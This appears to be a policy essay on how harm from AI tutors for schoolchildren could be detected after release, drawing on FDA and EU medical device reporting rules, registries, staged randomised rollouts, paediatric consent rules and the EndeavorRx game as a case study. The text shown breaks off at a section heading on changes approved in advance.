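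Nearly all the harm from an AI tutor could go unnoticed in individual pupils. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a pupil who has lost 0.1 SD scores 1.5 points less than she otherwise would have. She has no physical symptoms to reveal the loss. Her teacher cannot see the score she would have got without the tutor, and her marks would normally vary by more than 1.5 points from one test to the next. Researchers can detect the loss only by comparing many pupils like her with similar pupils who did not use the tutor. If every school in a district starts using it in the same term, the district no longer has such a comparison group.

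## Whether harm to pupils would be noticed after release

If an infusion pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose, a nurse will probably notice, and American and European law requires someone to report any serious harm. These reporting systems catch sudden, obvious failures well but often miss gradual ones. An AI tutor could fail in either way, and most schools have no comparable system.

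### Reporting duties in the United States

The pump's maker has the main duty to report. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the maker must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If the maker has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public, it must report within five working days.

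The maker's duty to report doesn't depend on proof that its device was to blame. The FDA's *Attachment C*, a summary of the rules, notes that the information can come from any source, so a nurse's phone call is enough. Makers therefore have to keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and check whether each describes something they must report.

Hospitals and nursing homes that suspect a device caused a death must tell both the FDA and the maker within ten working days. They report serious injuries only to the maker, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, so if a nurse stops a faulty pump in time, the maker may never hear about the fault.

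### Reporting duties in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires makers to report a serious threat to public health within two days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within ten days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. A maker that isn't sure whether an incident counts must still report it. Makers must then investigate each incident, and if they have to correct or withdraw the device, they must send users a notice that doesn't understate the risk.

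Device makers must also look for problems instead of waiting for complaints. For any device above the lowest risk class, the maker writes a regular safety report on its benefits and risks. The report includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device, which a regulator needs to calculate the rate of incidents.

Device makers must also tell regulators about a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty, called trend reporting, is the part of device law best suited to detecting harm that develops slowly, but it works only if somebody records the minor incidents.

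Some of these duties may soon become lighter. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would give makers 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Makers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports every two years after the first year, rather than every year.

### MAUDE, follow-up studies and recalls

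The FDA puts the American reports in a public database called MAUDE. The agency receives several hundred thousand a year, some of them sent voluntarily by patients and health workers, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

MAUDE alone can't show how often a device fails. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that many events go unreported, that reports can be inaccurate, and that often nobody has verified that the device caused the problem. The database also lacks information on how often people use each device, so two hundred reports about one pump might mean that it is dangerous or just that most hospitals own one.

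If the reports leave an important question open, the FDA can order the maker to study the device in ordinary use. It can do this for class II and III devices whose failure could have serious consequences or that it expects many children to use. The FDA can also make a follow-up study a condition of premarket approval. Study orders can come late. For metal-on-metal hip implants, they came a year after the recall of one model, the ASR.

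Makers usually recall faulty devices voluntarily. If a maker refuses, the FDA may order a recall (RAPS, *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*). A recall doesn't always require the maker to take the product back. For software, the maker may only have to install a correction or warn users about the fault.

### The record for AI devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a review of 903 AI devices by Windecker and colleagues, reports that makers had recalled 43 of the devices, or 4.8 percent. Half of those recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation.

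*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a second count led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. The most common causes of recall were wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the team's figures. These totals depend partly on how recalls are counted, because a single fault can lead to several recall numbers.

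Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices in Windecker's review had a reported clinical study. Since 505 of all 903 devices had one, the recall rates were:

with a reported study = 13 ÷ 505 = 2.6 percent

without one = 30 ÷ 398 = 7.5 percent

We would expect this difference if some makers were finding faults after release that a clinical study would have revealed earlier. But it does not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in other ways.

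Reports of harm are less informative than recalls. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16 percent described actual harm. According to the review, such reports can't provide a reliable estimate of how common harm is. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic and colleagues, examines reports about AI devices in the MAUDE database. StarFish Medical, a company that develops medical devices, says the study found that most of these reports were about two devices and had nothing to do with the AI.

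It is more likely that many AI failures in the other devices went unreported than that the AI hardly ever failed. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong results before release "frequently" do worse in ordinary clinics.

### Why gradual failures go unreported

A report starts when someone notices a malfunction or an injured patient. Software that finds 87 of every 100 cancers in a hospital's scans might find only 80 after the hospital buys new scanners that produce slightly different pictures. It would show no error message, and a radiologist who came across a missed cancer may not suspect a new problem, because the software always missed some. To discover the seven extra misses, somebody would have to compare the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses for many patients.

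Software can fail after release because the material it receives changes, which engineers call *covariate shift*, or because the relationship between that material and the right answer changes, which they call *concept drift*. StarFish Medical points out that MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reports about medical device problems, has no mechanism for reporting such failures.

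The US Congressional Research Service notes that Congress told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, and that in September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring their real-world performance. One option is to stop depending on people to report problems. Researchers who studied 93 device safety communications called for automatic data collection and continuous analysis, according to RAPS. AI tutors could supply such data easily, but their records do not show what a pupil can do without the tutor.

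### Two school cases

A system that relies on reports needs a recognisable event, a plausible cause, a person with a duty to report and a count of users. How well such a system would detect an AI tutor's failures depends on the type of harm. One failure would be a tutor telling a 13-year-old to concentrate on the next step of an equation after she types that she wants to hurt herself. Another would be a tutor leaving a class slightly worse at algebra than ordinary lessons would have.

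| What reporting needs | Mishandled mention of self-harm | Slightly worse algebra |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable event | Yes, the reply is in the transcript | No, each pupil's marks look normal |
| A plausible cause | Yes, the tutor's reply | Unclear, since the teacher, the timetable or the test could explain it |
| A person with a duty to report | School staff, but only within the child protection system | Nobody |
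| A count of users | Yes, the supplier can count conversations | Yes, but there are no incidents to divide by it |

The self-harm case fits the rules for device reporting well. It may be impossible to establish that the tutor's reply led to an injury, but American device makers must report an injury if their product may have contributed to it. School staff in England already have a relevant duty. *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education Transcript*, from a government training course, tells them to follow the statutory safeguarding guidance for any such concern, whether or not it involves AI.

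Someone still has to see the transcript, though. The English standards rely on the product to alert the school's safeguarding lead, but a tutor that doesn't detect a cry for help won't send an alert. A separate program could check the tutor's conversations, or staff could read a random sample.

Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials in England, uses a separate checker for Aila, its lesson-planning tool for teachers. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, explain that the checker receives Aila's output but not the teacher's request, so the request can't affect the result. They deliberately made the checker oversensitive. Oak can tolerate blocking some harmless lesson plans, but a similar setting on an AI tutor could send safeguarding leads more false alarms than they can handle.

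The algebra case is much harder because chance alone produces differences bigger than the harm. If two classes of 30 pupils had identical teaching, the typical gap between their average scores would be:

√(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26 SD

A teacher therefore cannot tell from her own class's results that a tutor has lowered them by 0.1 SD. She may also trust the tutor too much. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* cites a randomised experiment in which teachers were more likely to let serious grading errors stand when the errors were labelled as AI-made than when they were labelled as human.

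### How many clean tests are enough

Even a serious, recognisable failure can be too rare for tests to catch before release. If a tutor fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

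By the statistical rule of three, after 3,000 conversations without a harmful response, the true rate of such responses could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. An assessor needs 300,000 conversations without one to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

That rate may sound low enough. But if the 450,000 pupils whom England's programme could reach each had 50 conversations a year, the expected number of failures would be:

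450,000 × 50 × 1/100,000 = 225

An assessor could run 300,000 conversations by having one language model play the pupil and another judge the tutor's replies. But if the judge missed half of the real failures, the assessor would need 600,000 conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have to read through about 300 false alarms from the original 300,000 conversations to find any real failures.

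Assessors can test for a known danger far more efficiently by simulating the situation in which it arises. Suppose pupils mention self-harm in one conversation in 1,000. If an assessor simulates 300 such conversations and the tutor handles them all properly, the assessor can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 in that situation. This is equivalent to ruling out a rate of such failures above 1 in 100,000 across all conversations, which would take about 300,000 conversations to establish by testing a random sample.

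This shortcut works only if the simulated pupils write like real ones, and it covers only dangers somebody has thought of. Clark and colleagues had trouble with realism when they tested Aila. They generated over 1,000 lessons automatically, but without a teacher's requests, Aila produced the most school-appropriate version of each lesson, so they also used some of the 45,000 lessons users had created since the launch.

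A widely used tutor will have far more conversations than any assessor can run, so monitoring after release could reveal rarer failures. But if the 450,000 pupils were spread across 4,500 schools, with 100 users in each, a typical school would see one failure in 20 years, and its staff would have no reason to suspect a pattern. A national body that received reports of even a tenth of the 225 failures a year would have about 22 each year to compare.

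### What exists in England

The English standards in *Generative AI* cover much of what a school needs to notice a sudden failure. The product should keep logs, and it should not work until the school has confirmed the contact details of its safeguarding lead, who should receive high-risk alerts within an agreed time. The supplier should have a formal complaints process so that schools can get safety problems escalated and resolved quickly.

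*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools 2026* (2026) quotes statutory guidance that requires schools to have suitable filtering and monitoring systems and to review regularly how well these work.

The standards do not require suppliers to report failures to the government or to other schools that use the same product. A supplier could receive the same complaint from ten schools and deal with each one privately. Because schools choose their own products, as the Department for Education notes, officials would not automatically know which schools to warn.

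A national reporting duty would not require many new systems, because the standards already include logs, safeguarding leads and complaints processes. The government would need to say which failures suppliers must report, set a deadline and give someone the job of reading the reports.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act comes closer to the device system. Under Article 72, the maker of a high-risk AI system must have a plan for monitoring it after release, and collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 73, the maker must report serious incidents to the national authority, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. A school that identifies a serious incident must also tell the maker and the authority. These duties will take effect for AI tutors in December 2027.

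The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a tutor ignored a pupil's mention of self-harm, the maker would probably have to report it if she then seriously injured herself, but probably not if a friend stepped in and she came to no harm. American device law is stricter on this point because it also covers malfunctions that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again.

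Making pupils slightly worse at algebra is not a serious incident under any ordinary reading. The monitoring in Article 72 would not cover this harm either, because it is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and the Act does not require that pupils learn. Neither Article 72 nor the article on serious incidents applies to tutors outside the high-risk category.

### Incident databases and known incidents

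Outside these laws, the public record of AI failures depends mostly on journalists. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, but its editors draw largely on news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a monitor that scans the news automatically. Neither has figures on how many people use each product or the power to make a company hand over its records.

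The school incidents that become public tend to be dramatic. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a 16-year-old outside his school after an AI security system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. Earlier that year, *Forbes* tested SchoolGPT, a study chatbot from the company Knowunity, and reported that it had given instructions for making fentanyl. Common Sense Media's findings on chatbots and suicidal thinking also came from tests, using simulated users.

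These cases are very weak evidence of how often AI tutors fail. A journalist could not tell from a class's transcripts that it had fallen slightly behind in algebra, because each conversation might look good.

### Linking tutor use to test results

A registry of AI tutors could detect slow harm, as joint replacement registries did with metal hips. It would record which AI tutor and version each pupil used, when, and for how long. Analysts would link these records to the pupil's later test results and compare her with similar pupils who had used another tutor or none. Neither the supplier nor the school can do this alone, because the supplier has the records of use and the school has the test results.

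A national registry would have enough data to make a loss of 0.1 SD obvious. If it compared 4,500 schools using a tutor with 4,500 similar schools not using it, the standard error would be about 0.01 SD.

The main difficulty is finding similar pupils to compare with the tutor's users. England's programme is for disadvantaged children, who already score lower on average than others, so a simple comparison would make even a good tutor look harmful. Analysts can adjust for earlier scores and family income, but not for everything that leads a school to buy a tutor or a pupil to use it. A registry could give a strong warning about a tutor whose users fell far behind, but much weaker evidence of a loss of 0.05 SD, because a small difference between the schools being compared could produce the same gap.

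How soon a registry could detect harm also depends on how often pupils are tested. American states must test pupils in mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, so a registry there could detect a loss within about a year. In England, pupils take national mathematics tests at 11 and then GCSEs at 16. If a girl there started using a tutor at 12, the registry would have no new results for her until she was 16, unless her school shared its own test results.

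Setting up a registry doesn't guarantee good data. Holtzman and Redberg, commenting on a review of European heart and orthopaedic registries, describe wide differences in how the registries are run and how they collect and report data. A registry of AI tutors would need rules for seemingly simple matters, such as whether leaving a tutor open in another window counts as use.

Privacy is the most serious drawback. The registry would hold a record of each child's education that could stay linked to her for years. From the tutor, it would need only the product, the version and the hours of use, not her conversations, and a separate body could link the records and remove the names before analysts saw them. But large databases about children tend to be used for other purposes. In 2022, the Information Commissioner reprimanded the Department for Education over a database of the learning records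 of up to 28 million people. A screening company had used it to check the ages of people opening online gambling accounts.

### Releasing a tutor in random stages

Alternatively, a government could introduce a tutor gradually and choose at random which schools get it first. The schools still waiting would be a fair comparison group.

If England brought a tutor into 4,500 schools over three years, it could start with 1,500 chosen by lottery, add another 1,500 a year later and the rest the year after. Under the assumptions that gave 258 schools for an ordinary trial, analysts would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 SD after the first year. After the second year, they could compare 1,500 schools that had used the tutor for two years with 1,500 that had never had it, and detect an effect of about 0.03 SD. A loss of that size would move the average pupil only from the 50th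 to the 49th percentile, a change far too small for any teacher to notice.

Brookings proposes that individual American districts introduce a tool in stages. A few low-stakes classrooms would use the tool for a semester, and an independent evaluator would receive weekly logs. If the tool met targets for learning and fairness that the district had set in advance, about 5 percent of pupils would use it for the next semester. The whole district would adopt it only after a second good evaluation, and the state would then audit it every year. The full process would take about 30 months.

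The 5 percent stage would be most informative if the district chose those pupils at random, but the size of effect it could detect would still depend on the size of the district. In a district of 20,000 pupils with good records of earlier scores, analysts could detect an effect as small as about 0.06 SD. In a district of 2,000, only 100 pupils would have the tool and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.2 SD, so a small district could easily approve a harmful tutor twice. Brookings also suggests a standing network of volunteer districts that would run quick randomised trials of new tools every term, which would help small districts if they pooled their pupils.

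*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* argues for similar caution if AI devices from faster approval routes prove more prone to problems. Clinics would not adopt new devices widely until there was robust evidence. In the meantime, makers would introduce them in a controlled way with closer monitoring.

Releasing a tutor to schools in random stages can intrude less on pupils' privacy than a registry. Analysts need to know only when each school started and how its pupils scored on average, so nobody has to keep a history of each child's use. The privacy advantage is smaller in Brookings' version, because an outside evaluator would receive weekly logs that might contain what children typed.

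The other drawback is that pupils in the last group of schools wait two years for a tutor that may be good, while pupils in the first group suffer most if it is harmful. A lottery at least assigns these risks fairly, and a government that can't supply every school at once has to make some wait anyway.

Once the last schools have started using AI tutors, no schools are left for comparison. A harm that took five years to appear would therefore go undetected in a three-year rollout unless the government made some randomly chosen schools wait longer or linked pupils' records.

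## What changes because pupils are minors

A government that rolls out an AI tutor by lottery enrols children in an experiment they did not ask to join. Researchers who test a medical device on American children usually need a parent's permission, and often the child's agreement too. The rules for research in classrooms are often looser. The FDA also has extra powers over devices that many children use, but few AI medical devices come with evidence from children.

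### Permission, assent and risk

Before an American device trial with children can start, an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research, must approve it. The conditions in eCFR's *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* (2001), from the online edition of federal regulations, depend on the risk:

| Risk to the child | What the board must find | Whose permission |
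|---|---|---|
| Minimal, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up | The risk really is minimal | One parent may be enough |
| Higher, but the child may benefit directly | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent may be enough |
| Higher, with no direct benefit | The risk is only slightly above minimal, and the trial should yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Normally both parents |

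A trial that meets none of these conditions can go ahead only if the head of the FDA agrees, after consulting experts and the public.

The board must also decide whether the children are old and mature enough to give their *assent*, which means actively agreeing to take part, not just failing to object. But the board can waive assent, for instance if the trial offers an important treatment that the child can't get elsewhere. The federal health department has very similar rules for the research it funds, according to a University of Kentucky summary (2025).

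A review board would probably decide that a trial in which pupils studied fractions with an AI tutor for a few weeks posed minimal risk. Applying the device rules would add little except the need for parents' permission and pupils' assent. The rules would matter more if the trial lasted a year or the tutor talked to pupils about their feelings.

### When adult data can stand in for children's

Makers often test devices on adults first, which protects children from early mistakes but leaves doctors unsure how well the devices work in children. FDA's *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016) explains when a maker may rely on adult data to support use in children. The disease and the device's effects must be similar enough in adults and children, the adult trial must have measured something relevant to children, and the data must be of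 high quality.

The FDA judges effectiveness and safety separately. A device might work equally well in a teenager and an adult but be riskier for the teenager, whose bones are still growing. The FDA is more willing to accept adult data on effectiveness than on safety. It also counts all patients under 22 as paediatric and divides them into four age groups, because evidence from 17-year-olds may not apply well to toddlers.

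The same test would rule out using much of the evidence from university students to approve AI tutors in primary schools, because those students usually have more reason than children to use a tutor to learn. Results from adults could support a claim that a tutor gets its mathematics right, but hardly a claim that young children won't become attached to it.

However, the guidance doesn't apply to 510(k) clearance, the route nearly all AI devices take. On that route, the maker compares its device with an older one, which may never have had a trial in children either.

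### Follow-up studies

The FDA can order follow-up studies of a device that many children use, even if the maker has labelled it only for adults. One reason to order a study is that the evidence before sale came from a surrogate measure, according to FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022). The maker must submit a plan within 30 days and start within 15 months, and the FDA recommends enrolling every participant within two years. For devices used by many children, the study can follow patients for more than 36 months, according to a copy of FDA guidance posted by MDCPP.

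A similar power would suit AI tutors. A regulator could let schools use a tutor based on results from an end-of-unit test, and order its maker to find out what pupils still knew three years later. However, the FDA doesn't have to use its power.

### How few AI devices have evidence from children

Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined 952 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 42, or 4.4 percent, had labels that specifically included patients under 18, and five different products were exclusively for children. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages". Nearly 60 percent did not mention age, which US labeling rules allow.

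Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, got a higher count, 149 of 876 devices, probably because they included products labelled for all ages. They also checked what data the makers had used to test these 149 devices:

- 28 reported data that included children
- 22 reported data from adults only
- 99 did not report whether the data included children

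Fewer than one in five of the AI devices labelled for children came with public evidence of testing on children, though some makers may have given the FDA evidence that its public summaries leave out. Devices specifically labelled for children seem to get more testing than others. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a registered clinical trial for 14 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent of the rest.

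The FDA has detailed rules to protect children during trials, but it often lets makers sell AI devices for children without publishing evidence from a trial that included children. People who want AI tutors regulated like medical devices should therefore be careful about which parts of the FDA's system they copy.

### Lighter rules for classroom research

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on research with people, exempts many studies of normal educational practice. To qualify, a study must take place in an ordinary educational setting and be unlikely to harm pupils' chances of learning required material. The exemption explicitly covers comparisons between teaching methods, so it might cover a trial in which half the classes in a school learned fractions with an AI tutor and half without one. If it did, the Common Rule would not require permission from parents or assent from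 pupils.

Universities and school districts can still require both. The Department of Education has its own requirements, including parental consent for some surveys on sensitive subjects such as mental health. A chatbot that did not exist three years ago also may not count as normal educational practice. But the Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research, so a company that pays for its own A/B tests may not need any ethics review.

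The exemption is sensible because schools could hardly study ordinary teaching if every parent had to sign a form before a teacher tried a new worksheet. A trial of an AI tutor also exposes pupils to no more risk than buying the tutor for everyone, which needs no research review. If only trials faced strict rules, schools would have a reason to buy the tutor without testing it first.

### Pupils who cannot refuse

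Parents can normally refuse a medical device for their child, but they may not know that the school uses an AI tutor. Children are legally required to be in school, and most families can't easily change schools or teach at home. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American law on children's online privacy, has long let schools consent on parents' behalf when a company collects data only for education.

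Even a right to refuse may be of little use once a tutor is part of the lesson. In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device and then discussed the work as a class. A girl who opted out of such a lesson would leave her partner to work alone and have little to add to the discussion. She might also have to explain to her classmates why she wasn't taking part.

If pupils can't refuse an AI tutor, that is an argument for a stricter approval standard than the one for adult devices. A patient who can refuse a device has some protection if the regulator makes a mistake. A pupil without that choice depends much more on the regulator, which should therefore demand better evidence before it lets a school require her to use the product.

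The reply is that schools regularly impose things on children without asking parents for permission, such as a new reading scheme or a new way of teaching fractions, and some of these changes turn out badly. Asking about every piece of software would also be impractical. The average American pupil uses 48 digital tools in a school year, according to Mote's *Written testimony* to the Senate (2026), and parents who received 48 consent forms would soon sign them without reading them.

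Delay can also harm children, who can't choose for themselves. Mote describes an AI tutoring programme in Duval County, Florida, where second-graders with the tutor were 28 percentage points more likely to reach the expected standard in English. If that result is right, many of them would have missed that gain under a long delay. Yeseul Do, a former high school teacher writing in a New York University law journal, worries that school bans on ChatGPT will widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils. In a 2023 survey that Do cites, 72 percent of white American teenagers had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 56 percent of Black teenagers. ChatGPT has become far better known since then, so that gap has probably shrunk. But pupils from richer homes can still more easily pay for good tools when their schools provide none.

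The comparison with a new reading scheme is fair when the tutor only explains fractions, but much weaker when it does things a textbook can't. A parent can read a whole textbook, and every child gets the same one. An AI tutor has a separate conversation with each child and records what she types, and her messages may be the first sign that she is unhappy. A regulator could reasonably check those features strictly and treat the quality of the explanations more like that of a textbook.

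Schools could also give pupils a say as a group, even if individual assent is impractical. Davies reports that pupils consulted in England wanted AI tools proven safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide that assurance, but they also wanted to take part in the decisions.

### EndeavorRx: the trial

EndeavorRx is a video game that doctors prescribe to children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The FDA authorised it in June 2020 for ages 8 to 12, through the De Novo route. The child tilts a phone or tablet to steer and taps the right targets, while the software adjusts the difficulty to her performance. She plays for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, and the game locks when her time is up. Like an AI tutor, it adapts to each child and is meant to improve what she can do when she isn't using it.

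The game's maker, Akili Interactive Labs, paid for the main trial, which Kollins and colleagues reported in *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (2020). Researchers at 20 American centres assessed 857 children and enrolled 348. Most of the others scored too well on a test of attention to qualify. The researchers also excluded children with other significant psychiatric conditions, and no child took ADHD medication during the trial.

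The researchers randomly gave 180 children EndeavorRx and 168 a control game, which had similar rewards but lacked the adaptive training. Neither the families nor the assessors knew which game a child had. The children played at home for four weeks and then took the attention test again.

The test, called TOVA, is a long and deliberately dull computer task that measures how quickly and consistently a child responds. Scores rose by 0.93 points on average with EndeavorRx and by 0.03 points with the control game, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). The changes varied widely between children, with a standard deviation of about 3.15 points:

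effect = (0.93 − 0.03) ÷ 3.15 = 0.29 SD

This figure is not directly comparable with the effects in tutoring trials, because it uses the spread of the children's changes instead of the spread of their scores.

Parents and clinicians also filled in questionnaires about the children's symptoms and everyday difficulties. Children in both groups improved on these, with no significant difference between them. Parents of children who used EndeavorRx were more likely to say their child's attention had improved, according to a review, *Game-based digital therapeutics for children and adolescents*. Side effects were mostly mild, such as frustration and headaches, and none was serious.

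Without a control game, the questionnaires would have looked like good evidence for EndeavorRx. Parents may report improvement because they hope for it, or because families tend to join trials when symptoms are bad, and symptoms that vary often ease without treatment. Trials of AI tutors have the same problem when they rely on reports from teachers and pupils.

### EndeavorRx: the FDA's reasoning and the objections

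The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN200026 · Akili Interactive Labs, Inc*, drew on five studies of more than 600 children. In one, 206 children played EndeavorRx for a month, stopped for a month and played again. Their everyday difficulties eased and stayed lower during the break. Children whose attention scores rose most also did better on short reading and mathematics tests.

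This study had no control group, and the main trial had shown that such ratings also improve with the control game. The link with reading and mathematics is only a correlation. A child who felt more at ease with being tested could have done better on all the tests even if the game had taught her nothing.

The FDA addressed the gap between test results and everyday behaviour partly through the label. It authorised EndeavorRx to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing" and required the label to say that children "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms". It intended doctors to use the game only alongside other treatment. The FDA also listed screen addiction and poorer sleep among the possible risks. It required makers of similar products to run clinical tests and record all harmful effects.

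Several specialists thought the evidence fell short. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at a video game-like digital intervention*, the psychiatrist Philip Asherson said that nobody had yet shown what a better TOVA score meant for a child's life. He noted that earlier programmes to train working memory had improved scores on memory tests but had no significant effect on ADHD. Elizabeth Liddle, who studies mental health at the University of Nottingham, said that children usually get better at such games, but that there is little evidence that the gains carry over to real life. She still found the trial promising as a first step.

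Catalá-López and Hutton (2020), in *Digital health interventions for children with ADHD*, praised the trial's size and design. They objected that four weeks was short and said that treatment should ultimately improve how children do at school and with other people. The trial also tested children straight after the last session, so it could not show whether the effect lasted.

### What became of EndeavorRx

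In December 2023, the FDA extended EndeavorRx's label to ages 13 to 17 (UCSF, *EndeavorRx, World's First and Only Prescription Video Game Treatment*). *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic* (Stamatis, Farlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial in that age group, which enrolled 162 teenagers and had no control group. The evidence for teenagers was therefore weaker than for younger children. In 2025, the FDA cleared Prismira, another company's product in the category that EndeavorRx had created.

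Akili had trouble getting insurers to pay. In September 2023 it announced it would sell directly to customers instead of through prescriptions. EndeavorRx brought in only $523,000 that year, while the company lost $59.5 million, according to BioPharma Dive (2024). In 2024, after several rounds of layoffs, Akili agreed to sell itself to another digital health company for about $34 million.

A similar game has since become China's first nationally certified digital treatment for ADHD. In *Efficacy and Safety of a Video Game–Like Digital Therapy Intervention*, Bao (2026) reports that 97 children aged 6 to 12 used it for four weeks while their parents had basic training in managing behaviour. Attention scores rose by about 2.5 points, and parents reported fewer symptoms. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the game, the parents' training or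 simply taking part.

### What the case suggests for AI tutors

Akili's game EndeavorRx shows that a regulator can review software meant to train a child's mind, and that a company can run a proper randomised trial of it. Gathering the evidence took far longer than the review. The main trial began in July 2016, and the FDA received Akili's application in April 2020 and authorised the game two months later.

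The FDA's decision also shows why it matters which outcome a regulator accepts. The agency approved a claim about a test score but left open the question that mattered most to parents. A regulator of AI tutors could avoid the same mistake by requiring a test of a skill that schools already want pupils to have, taken some time after they stop using the tutor.

A good trial of a tutor would also include an equivalent of the control game. The comparison group would use practice software that looked as new and took as long but had no AI tutor, so that excitement about a new product could not explain the result.

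Intended use matters here too. A company that sold much the same game to schools to "build focus", without mentioning ADHD, would probably not need FDA authorisation.

### Age, disability and language

A tutor that helps one group of pupils may not help another. Mote reports that the AI tutor in Duval County had no effect in the older grades, although those pupils used it as much as the second-graders did. In Sierra Leone, only the older grade gained. These results do not show that AI tutors generally suit one age group better, because the products, subjects and countries were different.

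Mote attributes the Duval County result to "developmental readiness", but this is conjecture. Second-graders are still learning to turn letters into sounds, which takes a lot of repetition and may suit software particularly well. Older pupils have to understand longer texts, so the difference could be due to what they were learning just as easily as to their age.

Pupils with disabilities may also respond differently, for better or worse. Mote tells senators that reading on screens is six to eight times less effective than reading books for building comprehension, but she makes an exception for pupils with disabilities, who may depend on digital text. Her figure looks far too high, because the meta-analysis she cites, by Delgado and colleagues, found an advantage for paper of only about 0.2 standard deviations. But the exception is important, because a rule against classroom screens would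 take away some pupils' only practical way to read.

Trials often exclude the children schools most need to know about. The EndeavorRx trial excluded children with other psychiatric conditions, and the label warns that the game may not suit children with colour blindness or some physical disabilities. If a trial of an AI tutor excluded pupils with special educational needs or pupils still learning the language of instruction, it should not support claims about them.

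Including a few such pupils is not enough either. Under the assumptions in the earlier calculations, a trial that randomly assigns individual pupils needs about 1,330 of them to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD between the tutor's effects on two groups, it needs:

pupils = 1,330 ÷ [s × (1 − s)]

Here s is the smaller group's share of the pupils. If one pupil in ten is still learning English, s is 0.1 and the trial needs about 14,800 pupils. If researchers recruit enough English learners to make up half the trial, it needs about 5,320. A regulator could ask for such recruitment whenever a maker wanted to sell its tutor for a group that might respond differently.

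### Habits of reliance

Many critics fear that children who start using AI tutors early will never learn to work without them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of children and AI, offers some evidence of the behaviour that worries these critics. In some of the studies, children copied AI-written text or asked for a complete answer before trying the problem. In others, pupils asked the AI questions they would once have asked classmates, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even fewer questions than before.

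These studies show that such things happen, but not how often. The review covered computing conferences, so it may have missed relevant work by psychologists and education researchers. Saha and colleagues also found that most of the proposed protections for young people existed only as ideas. Researchers had built a few and tested even fewer, and the tests often measured how well the software performed instead of whether it protected children.

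Mote also cites an experiment in which people accepted a chatbot's deliberately wrong answers 80 percent of the time. The participants were adults, and the experiment did not track whether they later lost any ability. The result is a reason to worry about children, who know less and may be easier to mislead, but it does not show that a habit formed at seven lasts until twelve.

That remains a conjecture, though a plausible one, because children are still learning how to check their work and how long to persist with a hard problem. The opposite is also possible, since a tutor that requires an attempt before it helps could teach a child to persist. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing the grade in which each school introduces a tutor, then giving all the pupils the same unfamiliar problems at age twelve, without AI.

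## Whether approval can keep up with products that change

A regulator that approves an AI tutor approves one version of it. Suppose it approves a maths tutor in August, and in January the maker replaces the tutor's language model. The tutor keeps its name and looks the same, but every reply now comes from a model that the regulator has never tested. Reviewing every such change would be slow, so the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance.

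### Changes approved in advance

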